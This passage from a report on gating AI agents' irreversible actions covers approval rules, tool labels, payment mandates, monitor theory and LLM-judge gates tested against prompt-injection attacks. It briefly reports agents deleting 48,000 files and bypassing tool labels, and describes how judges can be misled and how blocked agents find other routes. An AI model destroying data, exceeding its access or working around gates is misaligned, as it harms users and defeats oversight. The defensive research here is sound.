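The payment program already needs a person's approval above €5,000. Crane proposes something similar for destructive actions: a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. One of Crane's suggestions, typing the volume's name, doesn't meet that standard because an agent can type the name too. A message to someone's phone is better if the agent can't read it.

The second approver could also be another AI model, but then its mistakes may coincide with those of the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a way to measure this for models that write software and models that check it. If $P_{\text{emit}}$ is the rate at which the first makes errors and $P_{\text{miss}}$ is the rate at which the second misses errors that came from elsewhere, the share of cases in which an error gets past both is

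$$P_{\text{esc}} = \rho\, P_{\text{emit}}\, P_{\text{miss}}.$$

When the two models fail independently, $\rho$ equals 1. Suppose 2% of proposed payments are wrong and the second model usually misses one error in ten. If the failures are independent, 0.2% of proposed payments would be wrong and still get through. If the second model misses the first model's errors four times as often as usual, $\rho$ is 4 and the share rises to 0.8%.

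Ghanem expects models with shared training data to have a $\rho$ above 1, but presents this as a hypothesis to test across writing, defending and testing software. A person who reads the model's verdict before forming a view can also lose independence. An approval screen could reduce this problem by showing the invoice and bank details before the program's recommendation. A fixed check, such as comparing the account number with one the supplier confirmed by phone, may be more independent than a model or a person.

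### Does a "destructive" label bind anyone?

A gate could use labels on actions to determine when to apply any of these precautions. The best-known labels for AI agents are in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside tools. In MCP, a server offers the tools and a client, the application running the model, calls them. The server can attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool.

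| Label | Meaning | Value if the server gives none |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches outside systems | Yes |

These labels inform the client but don't block anything. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 text of the standard, clients must treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule doesn't require a client to stop when a tool is labeled "destructive". Under the same text, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but in standards of this kind "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement.

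The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write on the project's blog that a dishonest server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and that guarantees belong in network controls or sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. They also distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one. The cautious defaults help because a client that follows them treats every unlabeled tool as dangerous. But many servers provide no labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

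A client can still use the labels in a binding rule that its own gate enforces. For example, a company that runs its own servers can trust their labels and set the gate to refuse any unapproved call to a tool labeled destructive.

Even a label applied honestly may mark the wrong actions, because "destructive" doesn't mean "irreversible". A server could reasonably call moving a file to the recycle bin destructive, because it removes the file from its folder, but anyone can restore it. The server could also call sending an email or making a payment non-destructive, because each only adds a message or a ledger entry, even though nobody can make the recipient forget the email and the money may never come back. A frame should therefore keep its own record of how each action can be undone and for how long. In the PocketOS case, the agent called Railway's interface directly, so an MCP label would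 have had no effect.

### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed for AI agents that shop, goes further than a label because parties outside the agent check what the user has permitted. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was handing the protocol to the alliance, an industry body for open standards. A FIDO Alliance working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is now using AP2 as a starting point for the alliance's own specifications.

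Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for the purchase first signs an open mandate, which limits what the agent may buy and how much it may pay. The agent later finds a purchase and signs a closed mandate for that exact transaction. The merchant checks the purchase against the user's limits, and the company that provides the payment credential checks the payment. If a check fails, that company withholds the credential. AP2 requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even where a language model handles the conversation.

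For the payment program, part of an open mandate could look like this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "alder", "name": "Alder" }] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 1000000 },
    { "type": "payment.execution_date",
      "not_before": "2026-12-07T08:00:00Z",
      "not_after": "2026-12-07T18:00:00Z" }
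  ]
}
```

This allows payments to Alder of up to €10,000 during office hours on one day. The maximum is written as 1,000,000 because AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines it as a whole number of cents. But the document's own example gives 100.50, which isn't a whole number and looks like dollars. Someone who followed the example and wrote 10000 would limit the program to €100. It would be more dangerous if the user wrote cents and the checking software read euros, because the limit would become €1 million.

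The other standard limits include a total budget and a maximum number of repeat payments. The budget covers the mandate's whole life, so enforcing the program's €50,000 daily limit would require a new mandate each day. AP2 has no standard limit for the 72-hour wait after a change of bank details, but a company can define new limits if it specifies how to evaluate them. The company would also need to adapt its invoices, because each payment mandate must refer to a checkout signed by the merchant.

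AP2 also relies on the agent not to reuse a permission. It forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't approve several purchases under the same permission. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, and an attacker would ignore that rule. Whoever checks the mandates therefore has to keep a record of earlier ones, as with the single-use tokens described above. Short expiry times, which AP2 recommends, limit the damage.

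A mandate limits what the agent can commit the user to, but it doesn't make a payment easier to reverse. The signed mandates and receipts give both sides evidence in a later dispute. If the user approved a payment of up to €10,000 to Alder and the agent paid €9,000 for the wrong machine, every signature would still be valid.

### What a four-hour hold is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the economic case for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop wild land when development cannot be undone. An owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later. If the owner will learn more about the costs and benefits, comparing today's average estimates overstates the value of developing immediately. This holds even for an owner who is indifferent to risk, because the value of waiting comes from being able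 to act on the new information.

The payment program faces a small version of this choice. Let $p$ be the chance that a payment is wrong, $L$ the loss if it is released, $q$ the share of errors that a hold catches, and $c$ the cost of the hold. If $b$ is the benefit of a correct payment, the average results are

$$\text{release now: } (1-p)\,b - pL,$$

$$\text{hold first: } (1-p)\,b - p(1-q)\,L - c.$$

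A hold is better than immediate release when $pqL > c$, where $p$ is the probability of an error, $q$ is the share of errors the hold catches, $L$ is the loss from an error and $c$ is the cost of the hold. If an €8,000 payment has a 2% chance of being wrong, releasing it immediately loses €160 on average. A four-hour hold that catches three-quarters of errors cuts this to €40, so it is worth using if it costs less than €120, including staff time and any late fee.

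The hold is worth €120 only if the company never recovers a wrong payment after release. If it usually gets half the money back, the hold is worth €60. The hold is also worth less on smaller payments. On a €400 invoice it is worth at most €6, and paying someone to check the invoice would probably cost more. Extending the hold to a full day might catch 90% of errors instead of 75%, which would add €24 to the original €120 but require another 20 hours of waiting.

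The earlier €7,000 invoice has a €140 discount for early payment. A hold on it is worth up to €105, so if the hold made the program miss the discount, releasing the payment at once would be slightly better on average. A company might still prefer the hold if a single €7,000 loss would hurt it badly. In practice, it is better to start the hold four hours earlier.

All these figures depend on the catch rate, $q$, which depends on whether anyone reviews the payments during the hold. If the program holds a payment from midnight to four in the morning and nobody looks at it, $q$ is close to zero and the hold is almost useless. A company could measure $q$ by planting test errors among held payments and counting how many staff catch. Holding everything also has drawbacks, as Compound found when its mandatory wait delayed an urgent repair.

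### Small steps and missed deadlines

Rules that look at one action at a time can miss a loss that builds up across many. Shu and Wei give the formula for the simplest case. If each of $N$ independent actions has the same probability $p$ of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each action independently has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a loss, 10,000 actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. In practice, errors are often not independent, since one bug can spoil thousands of actions or none.

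A series of actions can be irreversible even when each action could be undone on its own. If a database has three copies, an agent can delete any one of them and restore it from the others. After it has deleted all three, there is nothing to restore from. The third deletion uses the same command as the first, so a rule can identify it as irreversible only by checking how many copies remain.

The payment program has a similar gap. It needs a person's approval for any payment above €5,000, but it could make ten payments of exactly €5,000 in a day without approval and reach the full €50,000 limit. The company could close the gap by requiring approval for any payment that would bring the total of unapproved payments to a supplier over the last 30 days above €5,000. A running total can also limit deletions. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000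 files in just over 100 seconds. At that average rate, a limit of 100 files an hour would have stopped it in under a second. The limit would have to count files rather than commands, because a single command can delete thousands of files.

Refusing to act can also be irreversible. Ghanem therefore lists reversibility and time-criticality as separate criteria for deciding how much autonomy a system should have. Shu and Wei propose a stricter boundary that gives AI systems no authority over irreversible decisions. This works where waiting is safe, but it offers little guidance when delay would also cause a permanent loss.

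Suppose the company's fire insurance expires at midnight and the program has already reached its daily limit. The gate blocks the premium, the cover lapses, and a fire breaks out the next morning. Paying the premium after the fire wouldn't cover the damage. The frame should give such payments a last safe time as well as a hold, set aside part of the daily limit for them, and escalate a blocked payment while someone can still approve it.

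## Which rules can be enforced before an action?

Some rules are clear, but no gate can enforce them. Suppose the company requires suppliers to confirm eventually that they received each payment. A finished record shows which payments were never confirmed, but the gate has to allow or block a payment before it is made, when there is no way to tell whether a confirmation will follow.

### Safety properties

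The daily limit is easier to enforce. A payment that takes the day's total to €51,500 breaks the limit at that moment, and nothing the program does later can change that. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. Let $P$ be the set of traces that the rule permits, and let $x_{\le n}$ be the first $n$ events of a trace $x$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $x$,

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P.$$

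In words, every forbidden trace starts with a "bad prefix", a finite series of events that no continuation $y$ can repair.

"Pay every approved invoice eventually" has no bad prefixes, because even if an invoice has been waiting for a year, the program could still pay it tomorrow. A rule like this, which can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far, is a liveness property. Many everyday rules combine a prohibition with an obligation. With "Pay every approved invoice and nothing else", a gate can block all other payments, but it can't ensure that every approved invoice is paid.

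Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which watches a program and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to stop a program whose trace so far breaks the rule, even if a later step would repair it, because the monitor can't predict whether that step will come. Two monitors in a row enforce both of their rules, so a company can check the supplier list in one place and the spending limits in another.

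Some rules can be checked only by comparing several possible traces. Whether a secret influenced an email, for instance, depends on what the email would have said if the secret had been different, but a monitor records only what actually happened. Schneider points out that monitors described as preventing leaks enforce a stricter safety property instead. FORGE's email rule is an example.

### Holding actions back

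A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied "edit automata", which can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and insert it later. An edit automaton could enforce the confirmation rule as follows:

1. The program proposes a payment, and the monitor holds it without contacting the bank.
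2. If a confirmation arrives, the monitor releases the payment and then the confirmation.
3. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never leaves.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique works for a class of rules they call infinite renewal properties, as long as the rule allows doing nothing and a program can test whether a finite trace complies. An infinite trace complies with such a rule if and only if infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties.

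The technique only works if the confirmation can arrive during the hold. A manager can confirm a held payment, but a supplier can't confirm receiving money that the company hasn't sent. Similarly, Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it.

Overlapping payments can also make a rule impossible to enforce. Suppose each payment needs its own confirmation, and the program always proposes the next payment before the previous one is confirmed. Some payment is then always unconfirmed, so a monitor that waits until every payment is confirmed will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues prove that no edit automaton can enforce such a rule while keeping all events in their original order. If the order of payments to different suppliers doesn't matter, the company can avoid the problem by releasing each payment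 with its own confirmation.

Tether, the gate for agents that run commands, holds actions back in a similar way. It runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system, uses the operating system's records to work out what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. A proxy holds each network request until the policy has approved everything the command has done so far. Sistla and colleagues report that, in tests on two collections of coding-agent runs, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0% in the other. That scope excludes attacks that act through something Tether can't trace, such as a database, and attacks that break no rule about files, privileges or network traffic.

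### What a gate can enforce exactly

A gate in front of an irreversible payment has to answer before the money leaves and can't take the answer back. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules such a gate can enforce under two requirements. The gate must be sound, so that whatever the agent proposes, the committed trace never contains a bad prefix. It must also be transparent, so that if everything the agent proposes is permitted, the gate changes nothing. Ray's main theorem says that, for any rule $P$ that permits at least one trace,

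$$\text{a gate can enforce } P \iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi].$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix. $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of sets that can be recognized by a machine with finitely many states, registers for data such as an account number, and counters, such as one running total per supplier. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of comparisons the machine may make, and $\Pi$ is a list of yes-or-no facts it can look up, which the theorem assumes are correct. So a gate can enforce a rule without altering permitted behavior if and only if every violation becomes evident at a definite point and the gate has enough memory to recognize that point.

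One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix.

For the other half, suppose that $P$ isn't a safety property. Then some forbidden trace $x$ has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of $x$ is also the start of some permitted trace. If the agent proposes $x$ one event at a time, a transparent gate has to allow each event. It therefore allows all of $x$, which breaks the rule.

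Ray applies this to the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". Suppose two agents both begin by proposing a payment, but only one of the payments is ever confirmed. The gate has to decide on each payment before it can tell the two cases apart.

| Gate's decision | A confirmation follows | No confirmation ever follows |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the payment | Rule satisfied | Rule broken, and the money is gone |
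| Block the payment | A permitted payment is lost | Rule satisfied |

Blocking the action is unfair to a company that would have complied, but the gate can't reverse an action once it allows it. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the gate would still sometimes make one of these errors. Ray also proves that letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't make any more rules enforceable. The paper doesn't prove the same for escalating to a person who may make mistakes.

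### Rewriting the rule

The confirmation rule becomes enforceable if its violations coincide with an action that the gate can refuse. Where the confirmation can come first, the simplest change is to reverse the order. The supplier confirms the amount and account number, and only then may the program pay invoice $i$:

$$\text{pay}(i) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{confirmed}(i).$$

If the company wants proof that the money arrived, it can instead limit how much is unconfirmed at once with the rule "do not pay a supplier while an earlier payment to that supplier is unconfirmed". If each payment is limited to €10,000, at most €10,000 per supplier is unconfirmed at any time. The last payment may still never be confirmed, and a supplier that is slow to confirm will get its next payment late. Schneider describes a similar rule for a seller who, after a customer has paid, may do nothing except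 provide the service. This stops the seller from turning to other business first, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing.

Adding a deadline to a rule doesn't let a gate enforce it. "The supplier must confirm within five days" is a safety property, because a violation shows as soon as the fifth day ends, but a gate can't stop the day from ending. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock.

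They compare two rules. The first forbids any login for three time units after a failed attempt, and the monitor can enforce it by refusing logins until enough time has passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the trace is still permitted, so the monitor has no violation to act on. A fourth tick would then break the rule, and the monitor can't refuse a tick. A gate can enforce a rule only if every violation occurs at an action it can block. The payment program's 72-hour wait meets this condition because only a payment can break it, but the 30-day payment deadline doesn't, because it is broken when time runs out.

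Schneider notes that a time limit becomes enforceable if it counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, because a monitor can stop the program before its next step. But stopping the program may defeat the rule's purpose. If a program must pay an invoice within its next 20 actions and has not done so after 19, the monitor could halt it before any action other than the payment. The program would then comply with the rule without paying the supplier.

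The monitor also can't easily make an overdue payment itself. An edit automaton can insert actions, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that it may lack the secret keys an action needs. In their model, it also acts only when the program proposes something, so it can't pay an invoice if the program proposes nothing. The company therefore needs a separate scheduler, which might propose paying unpaid invoices on day 25 and alert a person on day 28. Those proposals would pass through the gate like any others, and the company could still miss the deadline if its account were empty.

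### Can anyone tell whether a rule set ever forbids anything?

Because Cedar keeps no memory of earlier requests, its analysis tool can find rules that have no effect. Ray proves that, for rules with enough memory, no program can always determine whether a rule set forbids anything.

The proof uses two counters that the rules can raise, lower and compare with zero, which is enough to simulate any computer program. Ray turns a program into a rule set in which each event runs one instruction, and the rules forbid the event that would make the program halt. The rule set then forbids something exactly when the program eventually halts, and no method can determine in advance, for every program, whether that will happen. A gate can still enforce these rules easily, since it only has to run one instruction per event.

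Ray also describes a restricted class of rules for which a program can always find the answer. It has these main restrictions:

- Counters only go up.
- Each test compares one counter, with or without the proposed amount added, with a fixed number and never with another counter.
- A rule about individual suppliers looks only at the counters of the supplier named in the action.
- Separate rules don't refer to each other's counters or states.

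The class includes spending caps, quotas, rate limits, and the rule that an agent may not send anything after its user revokes access. The question is in PSPACE for this class, so the memory needed to answer it grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, though the time may grow much faster.

Two simplifications make the analysis possible. First, once a counter exceeds the largest number any rule compares it with, its exact value no longer matters. Under a cap of €50,000, totals of €50,001 and €9 million have the same effect, so the analysis can treat them as one value. Second, if a supplier can exceed its cap, it can do so with no other suppliers present, so the analysis needs to follow only one supplier, even if the company has thousands.

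The calendar-day limit fits this class if the gate starts a new counter for each date instead of resetting the old one, and a trusted clock supplies the date. The rolling 24-hour limit doesn't fit as written, because it subtracts payments as they age. A daily total that goes down when someone cancels a payment doesn't fit either. "Never pay Alder more than Birch" is outside the class because it compares two counters. A company can still use such rules, and someone may be able to analyze a particular one by hand, but an answer is no longer guaranteed.

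### Rules that need judgment

All these results assume that the gate can look up the facts. Ray's email example includes a rule that an agent must never send personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding whether a message contains personal data takes judgment. A gate can get a risk score between 0 and 1 from a judge, usually a language model, and block the message if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$.

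The judge will sometimes be wrong. The gate's false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of forbidden actions it allows. Lowering $\theta$ reduces misses and increases false blocks. A statistical result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 implies that, for any given information the judge receives, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-block rate. A more elaborate gate using the same information can't go below that limit.

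Knowing where an instruction came from can help a judge recognize an unauthorized tool call, but only if the judge can use that information. Ray gave judges 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except for whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and gave both calls the same score in the other 108.

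A judge that works well on one kind of violation may do poorly on another. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 85% of the violations in a small set that Ray put together, with 9% false blocks. It caught only 54% of the attackers' goals in AgentDojo, with 10% false blocks.

The chance of a miss also grows over a run, as small risks of irreversible loss do. If an agent proposes 20 forbidden actions and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%.

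### Choosing a threshold from examples

Ray sets the threshold with a method called conformal calibration. Someone collects $n$ known violations, the judge scores them, and the gate uses the $k$-th lowest score as its threshold, where

$$k = \lfloor (n+1)\,\delta / H \rfloor.$$

Here $\delta$ is the acceptable risk that a run with up to $H$ steps contains a missed violation, and the brackets mean rounding down. If $k$ is zero, there are too few examples to set a threshold, and the gate blocks everything. The guarantee holds on average if future violations resemble the collected ones.

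Ray tried this on 23 judges, using AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as permitted actions and its 35 attack goals as violations. At a risk target of 5% for a single action, the gate blocked every action with all 23 judges. Ray set aside half of the violations for testing, which left 17 or 18 to set the threshold. The method adds one to that number and takes 5% of the result, which rounds down to zero. It needs at least 19 violations for a 5% target on a single action, and 399 for the same target over a run of 20 steps. A company with enough complete runs to calibrate on can avoid this larger requirement.

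At a 10% target, the threshold was the lowest score the judge gave any violation in the calibration half, so one badly scored violation could lower it sharply. With Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the gate missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the permitted tasks. These judges saw only the text of each instruction, not the events leading up to it, so a judge with more context might do better. On Ray's own set of 60 labeled actions, where violations were easier to recognize, a 7-billion-parameter judge met the 10% target with only 3% false blocks.

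The guarantee fails if violations change after calibration, and an attacker has an incentive to change them. Ray shows that someone can mislead many judges by influencing the text they read. Spending caps and revocation rules don't have this weakness because they don't use the judge.

### What happened when the gates ran

Ray also tested two gates on a working agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 949 attacked AgentDojo runs per condition. The gates used different judges and thresholds.

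| Gate | Successful attacks (of 949) | Tool calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 0% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

The drop from 45 to 30 successful attacks could be due to chance. The drop to 4 is too large for that, but it doesn't show that the smaller judge is good at recognizing attacks. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking 78% of calls at random would leave about ten successful attacks. In the office-work tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, the stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

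Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray reran 389 of the attacked tasks with and without the stricter gate. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with the gate, because the agent took a different route after a block. For the lighter gate, the attack succeeded only without it in 29 tasks and only with it in 22.

For this reason, recordings made without a gate can't show how well a gate will work. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically until the gate blocks something. One then stops, while the other may propose a new violation. A gate can also make better decisions if it keeps a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step model with a 5% risk limit, the best gate that stored the first score blocked an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that used only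 the current score and step.

A company can reduce these problems by using the judge for fewer decisions. In the email example, the gate can check the approved list first and use the judge only for messages to people not on the list, so false blocks affect only those messages. If the company can't accept the remaining misses, it can forbid all email outside the list. That rule is stricter than the original, but a gate can enforce it exactly.

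## Do coded rules mean what the policy or the law says?

A gate can enforce a rule exactly and still do the wrong thing, because the rule may differ from the policy behind it. Suppose the payment program's rules began as three sentences in the accounts manual: "Pay suppliers promptly once the goods have arrived in good order. Get approval for unusual payments. Wait if a supplier's bank details have recently changed." To code them, somebody had to turn "unusual" into €5,000 and "recently" into 72 hours.

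Code needs an exact test for a vague word like "unusual". Suppose a policy requires a manager to approve unusual payments, and the program implements this as a limit of €5,000. The program will pay a €4,900 bill without approval, even if the supplier normally charges €200, but will require a manager to approve the ordinary €6,000 rent every month.

The manual also leaves out exceptions that any clerk would make without written instructions. If a clerk corrects a typing error in an account number after calling the supplier, the gate treats the correction as a change of details and holds the next payment for three days.

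Texts can also conflict. A contract may promise to pay a supplier within 14 days while the manual allows 30. Lawyers have conventions for such conflicts, such as letting a specific rule override a general one, and they consider each text's purpose. When a permission and a prohibition conflict in Cedar, the prohibition always applies, even if the permission comes from the more important text.

Finally, the program may not have the fact that a rule depends on. For example, a policy may require payment once goods have arrived in good order, which somebody has to open the box to confirm. If the program has only the courier's delivery scan, it will pay once the parcel has been scanned, whatever the condition of the goods.

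### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" more closely won't settle the matter. Hart called this feature of general rules their open texture.

Better drafting can reduce open texture but can't remove it, for two reasons that Hart gave in 1961. Lawmakers can't foresee every case, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, a council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not yet decided whether quiet matters more than a child's pleasure in a toy car.

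A program that enforces the park's ban on vehicles needs a definition of "vehicle" in advance. If a programmer defines a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, the program excludes an electric wheelchair and admits a horse and cart. The program could refer unclear cases to a park keeper, but some cases that need judgment don't look unclear. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart in 1958, imagined a group that wants to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle on any definition, so the program would refuse it without referring the case to the keeper, even though the rule's purpose may give no reason to ban it.

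### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its findings in July 2023, in more than 990 pages. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the scheme worked like this:

1. The system compared the income a person had declared with the income that employers had reported to the tax office.
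2. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the employer's reporting period, which was often the whole year.
4. If this average was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the system recorded a debt, and the department set about collecting it.

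The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. An average can't show what someone earned in a given fortnight. For example, a person might earn A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lose the job and claim benefit for 13 fortnights with no income. In this example, the benefit falls by half of any fortnightly income above A$300.

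| Fortnights | Actual income | Averaged income | Correct reduction | Reduction from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, working, no benefit | A$1,000 | A$500 | None | None |
| 14–26, on benefit | A$0 | A$500 | A$0 | A$100 a fortnight |

The program calculates a debt of 13 × A$100 = A$1,300, although the person owes nothing. The scheme also provided for a 10% penalty, which would add A$130.

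Averaging can also err against the government. If the same person had drawn benefit all year, the correct reduction would be A$350 in each working fortnight, or A$4,550 in total, while averaging gives 26 × A$100 = A$2,600. The method is reliable for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight of the reporting period, which is essentially the condition Australia's Solicitor-General gave in September 2019. Many people on benefits don't meet it. Peter Whiteford, who studies social policy, reports in The Conversation that around 53% of Australia's casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods in 2014.

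The department had previously reviewed about 20,000 of these discrepancies a year, and its staff asked employers for details when the person couldn't explain them. Robodebt was meant to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the scheme's online stage. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the designers could have expected that most debts would be raised without a reply from the person, and some people never received the letter.

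Officials knew about the mismatch between Robodebt's income averaging and the law. In 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The software did what officials wanted, so more careful coding would not have helped.

Outside checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme's business rules and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts, ruling that an average doesn't prove income. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore.

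In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that averaged income data could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a judge has since approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, and that Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

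### Three people code the same statute

People who code a law in good faith also produce different rules. In late 2020, Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. The assistants had already worked together on coding legislation. They used Defeasible Deontic Logic, a language for obligations, permissions and rules with exceptions. A simple example with one exception is

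$$r: \text{copies} \Rightarrow \text{infringes}, \qquad s: \text{copies},\ \text{fair use for study} \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{infringes}, \qquad s > r.$$

Rule $r$ treats copying as infringement, and rule $s$ makes an exception for study. The ranking $s > r$ gives the exception priority when both rules apply. Without a ranking, no conclusion follows.

In the first week, each assistant worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, including those for study, satire and news reporting. At the start of the second week, the assistants spent two hours agreeing on a shared list of terms, then separately coded three other sections. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) summarizes how closely their work agreed.

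| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2, with shared terms |
|---|---|---|
| Identical terms | 0–10% | 30–56% |
| Terms with the same meaning | About 50% | 85% |
| Identical rules | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules with the same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

On a separate measure that Witt and colleagues used to compare the coded rules, average similarity rose from 4.27% to 57.64%. Agreeing on terms first seems very useful. But the experiment had only three participants, and they coded different sections each week, so easier text or practice may explain part of the improvement. Even in the second week, about half or more of the rules still differed in meaning. The assistants also coded the statute without its case law, which a lawyer would normally consult.

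Three people can agree on a reading and all be wrong. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization* points out that only the courts can give an authentic interpretation, so researchers have no set of correct answers to check their work against. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) write in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* that earlier work largely treated coding as literal translation, while recent research treats it as interpretation and looks for ways to keep the code aligned with the law.

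### Catala

Catala is a programming language for statutes that Denis Merigoux and colleagues introduced in France in 2021. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each article directly below it. The benefit rule from the Robodebt example would look roughly like this:

```
Section 1. Income does not reduce the benefit.

  label section_1
  definition reduction equals $0

Section 2. If income in a fortnight exceeds $300,
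the benefit falls by half of the excess.

  exception section_1
  definition reduction under condition
    income > $300
  consequence equals
    (income - $300) * 50%
```

Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions elsewhere. The programming language Catala keeps that structure and places code below the legal text it implements, so a change to one section of the law usually means changing the code below it. If two exceptions apply to the same case and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one. Catala is designed for a lawyer and a programmer to write the code together, with the lawyer checking each piece against the article above it.

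Merigoux and colleagues tested Catala on French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation. France's tax administration has also worked with Catala's developers on a new version of its income tax program. The existing program uses M, an older in-house language. Catala suits both calculations well because they have detailed written rules.

Catala alone wouldn't have prevented Robodebt. The code above is correct, but it produces a false reduction if another program passes it an average as `income`. The layout does at least put the words "in a fortnight" right above the variable, which might prompt a reviewer to ask which fortnight the figure came from.

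### When a language model writes the rules

Language models can translate a policy into code much faster than people can, but they make interpretive errors too. FORGE, the gate that enforces Datalog rules on AI agents, includes a component for this. As Palumbo and colleagues describe it, a model first splits the policy into numbered requirements and writes rules for them. Four checks follow:

- Every requirement must have at least one rule, and every rule must name its requirement.
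- A model that hasn't seen the original text describes each rule in English, and the component compares this description with the requirement.
- Recorded runs of the agent show whether the rules make correct assumptions about the data. A rule that looks for the wrong field never applies, and it may not cause an error either.
- A language model reads the policy and judges each decision in the recorded runs. The component revises the rules until they give the same verdicts, unless the disagreement turns out to be the judge's mistake.

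The researchers translated an airline's customer service policy five times and tested each version on three new tasks, with five trials per task. Across the five translations, the agent succeeded in 67 of 75 trials. It succeeded in all 15 trials with a handwritten policy and with each of the two best translations, but in only 10 with the worst.

Seven of the eight failures came from one task, in which the gate blocked a cancellation that the airline's policy allowed. In simplified form, a customer may cancel if

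$$B \lor H \lor X \lor (I \land R),$$

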